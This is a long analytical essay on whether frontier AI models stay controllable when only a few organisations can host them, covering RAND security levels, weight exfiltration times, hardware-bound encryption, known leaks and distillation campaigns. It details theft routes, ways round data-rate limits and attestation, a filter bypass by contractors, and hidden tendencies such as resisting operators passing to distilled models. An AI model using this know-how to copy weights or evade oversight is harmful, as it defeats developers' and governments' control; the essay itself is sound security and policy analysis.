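Renting Hyperstack's 32 H100s costs $64 an hour, or $2 each. That comes to $512 for an eight-hour day and about $561,000 for a year of continuous use. Newer accelerators cost more each, but a host needs fewer of them. Eight B300s would cost the same $64 an hour if each rented for four times the price of an H100.

Buying costs more upfront than renting. The commenter who overestimated the number of H100s priced 35 at $875,000 to $1.4 million, or $25,000 to $40,000 each. At those prices, 32 would cost $800,000 to about $1.3 million, not including servers, networking, electricity and staff. Renting them for one and a half to two and a quarter years costs roughly the same. These are informal figures for an older chip, and shortages can change prices quickly, but they are probably right to within a factor of two or three.

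A business with $50 million in annual revenue could rent the hardware all year for about 1 percent of that revenue. The world has tens of thousands of businesses at least that large, as well as universities, hospital groups and government agencies. Many of them would have no reason to host such a model because they can buy access to it from someone else, and many lack the staff. Even if only one in ten were willing and able, there would be thousands of hosts.

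The supply of accelerators would not prevent thousands of organisations from hosting a very large model. If 10,000 organisations each ran one copy on eight accelerators, they would need 80,000 in total, no more than a single large training run can use. Government restrictions on chip sales reduce the supply in some countries, as Moonshot AI's troubles suggest, so the number of possible hosts varies considerably between countries.

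Even more organisations could host the model for a short period. Hyperstack's machines would cost $3,072 for a weekend, which almost any company and many individuals could afford. Forty-eight hours is enough to test a model, or to have it do a substantial piece of work without anyone else monitoring it.

The first premise therefore holds only for large services. The State of AI's guess that a few dozen organisations could serve Kimi K3 to customers is believable, and those organisations would account for most of its use. But thousands could run a copy for themselves, so hardware does not keep the number of hosts small when a model's weights are public. Hardware also gives little protection once a closed model's weights get out, so keeping the number of hosts small depends mainly on whether the developer can keep the weights secure.

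## Whether the weights can be kept where they are

A closed model will have few hosts only as long as its developer can keep others from getting the weights. One theft is enough to change that, because the thief can rent the hardware to run the model. Moonshot AI has published Kimi K3's weights, so the question of whether weights can be kept private applies only to closed models, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

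The usual scale for how well a developer guards its weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research institute with long ties to national security work. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They focused on weights partly because a developer's other secrets are harder to protect. Many employees need to know a model's design, and an engineer can memorise it, but hardly anyone needs to read the weights in full.

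### Attackers and security levels

RAND identified 38 ways attackers might get the weights, in nine categories. Attackers could run unauthorised code on the developer's machines, use stolen credentials, undermine the system that controls access, or bypass the main security system. They could also gain some access to data stores or networks, enter the buildings, tamper with products the developer buys, or recruit and pressure its staff. The remaining category covers attacks specific to AI, such as using a model's answers to imitate it.

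Few of these routes are speculative. RAND listed a route only if it found evidence of a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. A developer has to defend against all of them, since a thief will choose the easiest. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, describes security as a matter of "the strength of the weakest link".

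RAND also defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each security level (SL) is meant to withstand the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
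| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly states, in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The classes are points on a continuous scale, and RAND's judgement of which attackers could use which routes is a rounded average of expert opinion. The definitions are also cautious. RAND describes SL5, the highest security level, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" (quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai). A developer at that level could still lose its weights to a government that wanted them badly enough.

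A government might well want them that badly, since even a $10 million operation costs far less than developing a leading model.

### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has since researched how well the two developers protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. She called that level "well below what you need" against a state such as China.

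Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews and said RAND had done them without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can easily miss a control that a company does not disclose. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

But Anthropic had already conceded that it could not stop some attackers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's own assessment. Anthropic designed its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic said that no leading developer could stop them yet. So the dispute over the reviews is about how well the two companies would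 resist criminals, and neither side places them at SL4.

Excluding sophisticated insiders may help explain a rating just below SL3, since RAND expects an SL3 system to withstand insiders. Anthropic's safety policy has defined a sophisticated insider broadly, as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Read literally, this covers many of the employees best placed to steal the weights. It could also cover technicians at the cloud companies whose data centres run the models.

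Anthropic lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and machines run only programs on an approved list. Employees with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Limits on outgoing data should make a large transfer slow and easy to notice. attacksurfaceai notes that RAND asks for the approved list of programs only at SL4. The data limits fall a little short of SL4, because Anthropic enforces them in the network and RAND wants them in the hardware. A company can therefore be ahead of SL3 in some respects and behind it in others. Outsiders cannot judge how Anthropic compares overall, because Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version and did not indicate which six.

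Anthropic also expects keeping the weights secure to get harder, for three reasons that rud.is finds plausible. First, the company keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose own security varies, which gives attackers more places to attack. Second, AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defenders can adapt. Third, as developers get better at stopping distillation (training a rival model on a model's answers) and other misuse of their services, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

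Counting hosts can understate how many places a model's weights could be stolen from. A regulator would count a company as one host even if it ran its model in dozens of data centres, some of them owned by other companies.

The number of new hosts also depends on who steals the weights. A government that spends millions of dollars stealing a rival's best model has good reason to keep it secret, so the number of hosts might rise by only one or two. But other governments would not know about the new host, so they could not inspect it or shut it down. It would run the model without the developer's monitoring, and perhaps in a hurry to catch up. Criminals are more likely to sell or publish the weights, which could create thousands of hosts, but they are also the attackers that developers are best prepared for. Today's security therefore supports the claim that hosts will be few more than the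 claim that governments will know who they are.

### What better security costs

The leading developers can afford better protection. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

Much of the drawback of stronger security is lost speed and convenience. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that stronger security would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can reach. These measures could slow down work on new models. A researcher who can now install software in a minute might have to wait a day for someone to check it and copy it onto the isolated system. If a training run failed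 at night, fewer people would have permission to investigate.

A developer that sells access to a model also needs some outside connection to the machines that hold the weights, because customers expect to reach the model online at any hour. RAND treats this as a basic limit on how far a commercial developer can isolate its models.

The limit is looser for models that only employees use, which are a sensible place to start. attacksurfaceai proposes that developers apply a stricter standard to any internal model that poses more risk than their best public one, protecting it at least against the attackers in RAND's fourth class. Such models include versions without safeguards, kept for testing, and unreleased systems such as Anthropic's Model 2. OpenAI has accepted part of this principle. Its safety policy requires extra protection during development for models that reach its "Critical" level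 of capability, whether or not it releases them. But attacksurfaceai finds the details vague or missing, and some risky internal models might never be tested for that level.

Anthropic's roadmap included a project to build a mock research environment under extreme security, to find out the drawbacks of isolation. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that the same people could work on more immediate improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

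By October Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under such conditions. It spent most of its effort running real work in the prototype to measure the loss of productivity, and less on physical security, but it published no figure for the loss. It now plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future" and has begun adding some of the necessary controls to its working systems. This is more hopeful than the situation in May, but still far from moving the whole company into isolated environments.

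The main security goal in the roadmap is to harden Anthropic's internal systems broadly by 1 July 2027. Anthropic promises to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. In October it added the physical security of data centres, which matters more as the company builds its own. It also aims to keep central records of all critical development work by January 2027 and to have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models.

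These dates may come too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as the start of 2027, which would make the weights far more valuable to a rival state. The broad hardening is not among the projects it lists as expected to be finished by then. Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee how effective its defences will be against future attackers. Even if the roadmap goes to plan, the company could spend several months holding such a model behind defences that it does not expect to stop a state.

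### Tying weights to approved hardware

A developer can also make stolen files useless by encrypting the weights and sending the key only to machines it has approved. A thief who copied the 1.5 terabytes of encrypted files could not run the model without the key.

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard of this kind, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for developers whose customers, such as governments, insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains how it works. The customer's machine asks a separate service, the key broker, for a one-time challenge. The machine's processor, and if necessary its accelerator, then produces a signed statement that includes the challenge and a measurement of the running software. The broker checks that the signatures are genuine, current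 and unrevoked, and that the software matches what the developer approved. If so, it releases the key in a form that only that software on that machine can open. The developer can withdraw approval later.

If this worked reliably, it would considerably strengthen the argument that large models can be controlled because few organisations can host them. A developer could let ten governments run its model in their own data centres without giving any of them a usable copy to pass on. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique described the purpose as protecting "the model from the customer".

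The evidence so far is thin. OPAQUE says it has completed the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public version runs in one ordinary program, with made-up hardware statements and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic, but none checks a real accelerator's signature. A developer would need to test the exact machines it planned to use.

A more basic limit is that the broker trusts anything with a valid signature, so an attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip can impersonate an approved machine. OPAQUE acknowledges that researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind. The customers own the building and the machines, so they can take a chip to a laboratory. The method should stop a careless customer or an ordinary thief, but it may not stop a state that is determined to open the hardware. Such a state is also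 the attacker that developers are least able to stop by other means.

Encryption protects only the copies that a developer has encrypted, not weights that someone has already taken in readable form or that a developer has published. Similarly, withdrawing approval affects only machines that still have to request the key.

### Whether size protects the weights

RAND assumed in 2024 that leading models would be terabytes in size and keep growing, "making their unauthorized duplication or theft easier to monitor or prevent". One test of this is how long a model takes to send, which is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Kimi K3's published files total about 1.56 terabytes, or 12.5 trillion bits.

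| Speed of the connection | Time to send 1.56 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 14 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 35 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.5 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 21 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2 minutes |

A model's size alone does little to prevent theft. Many homes have connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit a second, and data centres have much faster ones, so without special precautions somebody could send a model of this size out of a building overnight or over a lunch break. A closed model with 10 trillion parameters, stored as compactly as Kimi K3, would take about 12 hours at 1 gigabit a second.

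The size of the weights helps keep them in place when a developer limits outgoing data, because the answers that customers pay for are tiny by comparison. Suppose a server with eight accelerators writes 50 tokens a second in each of 70 conversations, at about four bytes a token. It sends out 14 kilobytes of text a second. If the developer capped outgoing data at that rate, the server would need three and a half years to send out 1.56 terabytes of weights.

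Where the developer sets the limit matters a great deal. A service with a million such conversations at once sends out about 200 megabytes of text a second, which equals the size of the weights in a little over two hours. A limit at the outer edge of the company's network would have to let that much through, so it would reveal little. The limit needs to be close to the machines that hold the weights, which may be why RAND wants it in the hardware at SL4. The developer also has to make exceptions so that it can move the weights itself whenever it sets up new servers.

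Research finds that compression weakens this protection, because a thief can take a smaller version of the weights. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so a developer also needs guards, locked server rooms and rules about who may connect a storage device.

A model's size therefore makes its weights slower to steal, which helps only if the developer is monitoring for theft. If a limit stretches a theft from minutes to weeks, the security team has weeks to notice it.

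### Why nobody can recall a copy

Unlike someone who recovers a stolen painting, a developer that recovers a stolen hard drive full of weights can't be sure the thief has no other copies. Nothing in the files makes it possible to locate those copies or stops them from working, and courts and police can act only against the copies they know about.

Proving deletion is hard even for a developer that acts in good faith, because ordinary work produces so many copies. During training, developers regularly save the parameters so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. A developer that trained for 90 days and saved every six hours would write 360 of these checkpoints. For a model of Kimi K3's size, at 16 bits per parameter, they would fill about two petabytes. Developers discard many checkpoints during training, but the last few are nearly as good as the finished model. Developers also often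 divide the training accelerators into groups that work on different examples, and each group has its own copy of the parameters.

Serving customers creates more copies of the weights. A host that used 12,800 accelerators in groups of 64, with one copy per group, would hold 200 copies in accelerator memory, besides the files from which it loaded them and any backups. There are also variants of the original model. The newsletter attacksurfaceai lists versions without safeguards, versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and versions with extra training for specialists, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber. A thief who took any of these would get most of the original's capabilities. The newsletter recommends that companies make a full inventory of their internal models, which suggests that not all of them have one.

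An inspector checking that a developer had deleted a model could watch technicians wipe every disk on a list, but would have no way to confirm that the list was complete. Records of past copying would help, but the developer keeps them, so they are least reliable when the inspector has most reason to suspect the developer.

Technical tools don't close this gap yet. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It can detect a machine running the wrong model, but not a copy on a disconnected disk, which produces no answers to check. Encryption is a better option, since destroying the only key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. This works only if nobody ever stored the weights unencrypted or kept a spare key.

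A government that orders a company to delete a dangerous model must rely partly on the company's word that the model is gone. A developer that has guarded its weights well for three years can still lose control of them in the fourth, and improving its security afterwards will not restore that control.

### What thieves are known to have taken

In 2024 RAND knew of one clear case, and possibly a second, in which one of the most capable models of the time had leaked and could not be recovered. The cases it cites involved Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted a link that let anyone download it. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models.

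In both cases, the weights got out through people the developer had given a copy, or through those people's employees, so nobody had to break into the developer. This supports the intuition that fewer hosts are safer, at least for custody, because each additional holder adds employees who might leak the files. It also supports using something like the Weight Custody Manifest, if it can be made to work on real hardware.

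Other intruders have broken into leading developers' systems without any public sign that they took weights. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology, which the public learned only the following year. Such information can help a rival build its own model, but does not give it a working copy of OpenAI's. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. Getting into a company's systems falls far short of taking its weights, but the episode shows that intruders can get in without a state's resources.

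The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a misuse of access at Anthropic in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label training data found a flaw in the platform they worked on and used it to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could reach Claude Mythos Preview, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. They took no weights or customer data and did not enter Anthropic's core networks.

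Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the contractors could get only the model's answers. If they had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access by cancelling a key.

However, Anthropic acted on a tip from outside, after weeks in which its own monitoring had raised no alarm that led to action. This makes the public record less reassuring, though it contains no confirmed case of attackers breaking into a leading developer and stealing the weights of its best closed model. A state that had succeeded would keep quiet, and a company that noticed the theft might not announce it. The record is decent evidence that criminals have not done it, because stolen weights would probably have turned up for sale or for download, but it is much weaker evidence about governments.

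## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Even if a developer never loses its model's weights, a rival can train another model on the many answers it gives out. This is called distillation, and it gives the "student" model some of the "teacher" model's abilities. It is the most direct threat to premise 3, that others cannot soon get the same abilities.

Developers routinely distil their own models. For example, Google distils Gemini Flash from larger Gemini models to give customers a faster and cheaper option, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate in testimony.

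### Learning from probabilities and from text

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Someone who has the teacher's weights can read all of these probabilities. In each training step, both models receive the same text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

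KL(teacher‖student) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero only if the two models agree exactly. Suppose there are just three possible tokens, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

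A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The algorithm can compute from this one comparison that the student assigns too little probability to the first token and too much to the other two.

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token that the teacher picked. Training on answers alone therefore means raising the student's probability for whatever the teacher wrote. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, describes this as the dominant approach. In the example, the teacher writes the third token one time in ten, and each of those samples pushes the student the wrong way. Such errors cancel out over many samples, so the student still moves toward the same target. But it takes about 2,100 samples to estimate the teacher's 0.7 to within about one percentage point, while a person with the weights can read it directly.

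Longer answers make up for some of this. A page of working gives the student model many more steps to imitate than an answer of just "42". This is why people copying a model want its reasoning (the text it writes before answering), and why many leading developers hide it.

Distillers can use a teacher for more than examples to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists three other uses: extracting the teacher's reasoning, cleaning training data, and grading the student's attempts. Grading matters because much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour worked.

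### What students gain and what they miss

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek's R1, because DeepSeek published student models of several sizes, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The memory figures assume 4.25 bits per parameter, as in Kimi K3. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

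| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 356 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 17 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 4 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 1 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters and scores within ten points of it on both tests. Below 14 billion parameters, scores drop quickly. Both tests depend on reasoning, which distillation seems to pass on best. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

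Students also tend to improve only at what the distiller trains them on. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter student using only the text of GPT-5.2's answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 24 to 65 percent, but its GPQA score barely changed, from 35.7 to 36.5 percent. The AIME gain also depended heavily on the method. Another technique, with the same teacher and student, raised the score by only about three points.

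Long tasks are a harder test and more relevant to loss of control, because they require a model to work by itself. The student models in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) could consult a stronger adviser during training but had to take the final tests alone. A 9-billion-parameter student gained 9.9 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and 4.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. These gains were far smaller than the ones in mathematics. In a separate comparison, students that simply imitated the adviser reached 55.4, not far below the 59.8 reached by students that learned from having their own attempts scored.

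### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of getting around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April. By September, Anthropic's figure for Alibaba had reached 151 million, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

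| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

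The September figures add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The counts also include more than training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot AI also saved at least some of these exchanges for training, according to Anthropic.

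Also in September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a cybersecurity advisory about Chinese companies that distil American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

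The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the allegations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic later also accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from resellers. The White House made a similar accusation in April, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

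Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute and uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. But its evidence that the exchanges took place looks fairly strong. In February it said it had matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff, and other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. It is much harder for Anthropic to know what the exchanges contributed to the finished models, because the training happened on other companies' machines.

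The agencies' warning is less careful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies also say that Moonshot AI used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, about a month before Kimi K3 appeared. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Nathan Lambert, a US researcher who builds open models, concluded in August that Fable 5, as a teacher model, had probably had no impact on Kimi K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). The agencies may have secret evidence, but the public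 timeline supports Lambert's conclusion.

### How much distillation explains

Few people on either side think distillation is useless. They disagree about whether the Chinese developers would be far behind without it.

CNAS argues that Chinese developers are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and would hardly go to such lengths to distil American models if they gained nothing from it. It adds that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is relatively underdeveloped, so these developers may be getting that data from American models instead. This is a good argument that distillation is worth its cost, but that cost is low. A company would distil a model just to save a few months or a few million dollars, so the fact that it does so doesn't show that its whole programme depends on it.

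Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled text mainly gives a model a starting point, and that the large improvements come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed early on that a developer can skip the first step. Alongside R1, it trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. The model worked, though it was less efficient and a little odd. Beren expects that Chinese developers could pay experts in China to write examples if they lost access to American models. Beren works at Zyphra, a company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has relevant knowledge but also an interest in the issue.

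Lambert takes a similar view but allows for more exceptions. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he estimated that the February campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than anyone needs to imitate a teacher model's reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference, but that the larger campaigns could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has no training programme of its own. By August he thought distillation was becoming less important, because reinforcement learning accounted for a growing share of the final result.

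No one has directly measured how much distillation helps Chinese developers. As CNAS points out, that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI guessed from published results, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer match broad abilities with several times less computing power. Some Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the computing power of the American leaders, so an effect of that size would narrow the gap but not close it.

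Epoch AI's estimate seems the most reasonable of these. The agencies' "critical core" goes further than the public evidence supports, and Beren may underrate the value of a lead of some months. The important point for premise 3 is that distillation mostly helps organisations that can already train good models. It helps them catch up sooner, but it doesn't turn an ordinary company into a leading developer.

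### Whether safeguards and good conduct carry over

A host's filters are separate programs that check requests and answers, so training on the answers cannot reproduce them. A model's trained refusals could in theory pass to a student, but only if the distiller asks harmful questions and keeps the refusals in the data, which a company looking for coding skill has little reason to do. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Claude do not transfer. It also found in its own research that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects, because better reasoning helps there too.

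The filters do limit what a student can learn, because a teacher that refuses to write attacks provides no examples of them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be one reason Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at general work. Moonshot AI may equally have focused on other abilities.

Less visible traits are harder to predict. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's hidden tendencies from data unrelated to them. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) credits a 2025 study with establishing the effect. Much of the controlled evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same or similar models. *Imprinting* (2026) tested students that came from other model families and learned only from correct answers to ordinary questions. When a practical goal conflicted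 with human welfare, these students' choices still shifted towards the teacher's, becoming more or less cautious depending on the teacher.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied a rarer kind of behaviour. The researchers trained teacher models to refuse whenever a particular trigger appeared, and the teachers did so almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' full probabilities could inherit substantially more. However, general test-taking ability transferred even through text made up only of numbers.

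These results suggest that a student can pick up a broad disposition without anyone intending it, while a specific habit is often lost. A developer cannot count on its own careful training to make other companies' students safe, and a company that distils a model cannot assume it has copied only the skills. If a leading model had an undetected tendency to resist its operators, some of its students might acquire it, and their hosts would have even less reason to look for it than the original developer had.

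### Smaller students and more hosts

Distillation also weakens premise 1, because a student model can be much smaller than its teacher. Running R1 requires a server or a very expensive workstation, while many gaming computers have a graphics card that could hold its 32-billion-parameter student.

How far this applies to the largest models depends on how small a student can be and still keep the abilities that matter. A student a tenth of the size of Kimi K3 would have 280 billion parameters and take about 149 GB, so it would fit on one Nvidia B200 instead of the nine the full model needs. A student a hundredth of the size would take about 15 GB. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, is too optimistic as a general rule when it describes distillation as transferring abilities to smaller models "with minimal performance loss". Epoch AI would be "pretty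 surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad set of abilities. But narrow abilities survive much better, as the mathematics results show, and a student might keep the one dangerous skill while losing most of the others.

Making such a student is cheap. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once through 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations (six for each parameter and token). One H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would need about 530 hours, which would cost roughly $1,100 at $2 an hour. In practice, several H100s would share the work, and repeated passes and failed attempts would multiply the cost. The teacher's text costs more, at $60,000 for 4 billion tokens if bought at Kimi K3's price of $15 per million tokens of output. Thousands of organisations could afford that, though many would lack the expertise to choose good questions and filter the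 answers.

Distilling an open-weight model doesn't require fake accounts. Anyone who hosts Kimi K3 can train a student model on its full output probabilities, which is more efficient than training on its answers alone. Each of the few dozen organisations able to serve the full model could therefore produce smaller versions, and each of those could have far more hosts. CNAS describes a similar chain among Chinese developers, who can freely distil from one another once one of them has absorbed an American model's abilities.

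A student is a different model from its teacher, so if people lose control of the teacher, shutting down its few hosts still stops it, even if students are running elsewhere. But each capable student is another model that somebody could lose control of.

### What countermeasures cost ordinary users

Developers try to keep distillers out, limit what they learn, or both. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, blocks requests that match known campaigns, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Large campaigns stand out because they send many repetitive requests, but resellers mix distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts. Anthropic says that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

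These checks also burden honest users. Some lose access by mistake, and others must hand over identity documents. Academics also distil models for research, which Toner says people largely regard as legitimate, but they can look much like attackers. Privacy promises also limit these checks. Amazon guarantees that its cloud service does not share customers' requests with the developers of the models it offers, so a developer may not see a campaign that runs through Amazon.

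Providers can limit what distillers learn by making their answers less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine such defences and found most ineffective even against simple distillation. Rewording an answer, for example, leaves nearly everything a student model needs. Only removing the reasoning worked, but the teacher model's own accuracy in mathematics then fell from 78.4 to 12.6 percent.

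Commercial services avoid most of that loss by letting the model reason in private and showing users a summary. The user gets a good answer but is less able to check how the model reached it. The protection may also be temporary. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when attackers train the student further, ordinary API data can improve it as much as the full hidden reasoning would. Testers who stop after the first round of training therefore overrate a defence. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that whether a different defence appeared to work depended on how many questions the attacker could ask, what other data they had, and how they could use the service.

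The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, which could be serious for someone writing medical software.

Distillers can also respond to a defence by switching to a less protected model. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results. It turned instead to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. When several models have comparable abilities, those abilities are therefore only as well protected from copying as they are in the least protected model.

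Keeping a model off general sale works better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. But Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling API access soon, because customers depend on it and competitors would take those customers.

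## How long an ability stays with the leading developers

Distillation is only one way to catch up with a leading developer. Rivals can also hire its former staff, read published research or have the same ideas themselves. Premise 3 depends on how soon organisations beyond the original few hosts gain an ability through any combination of these routes.

After a delay, an open-weight model equals the best closed one, and anyone with a server of eight suitable accelerators can then have the ability. After a further delay, a small model equals a very large one, and a gaming computer may then be enough.

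### From the best closed model to the best open one

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, found the closed models that performed about equally well, and counted the months between the release dates.

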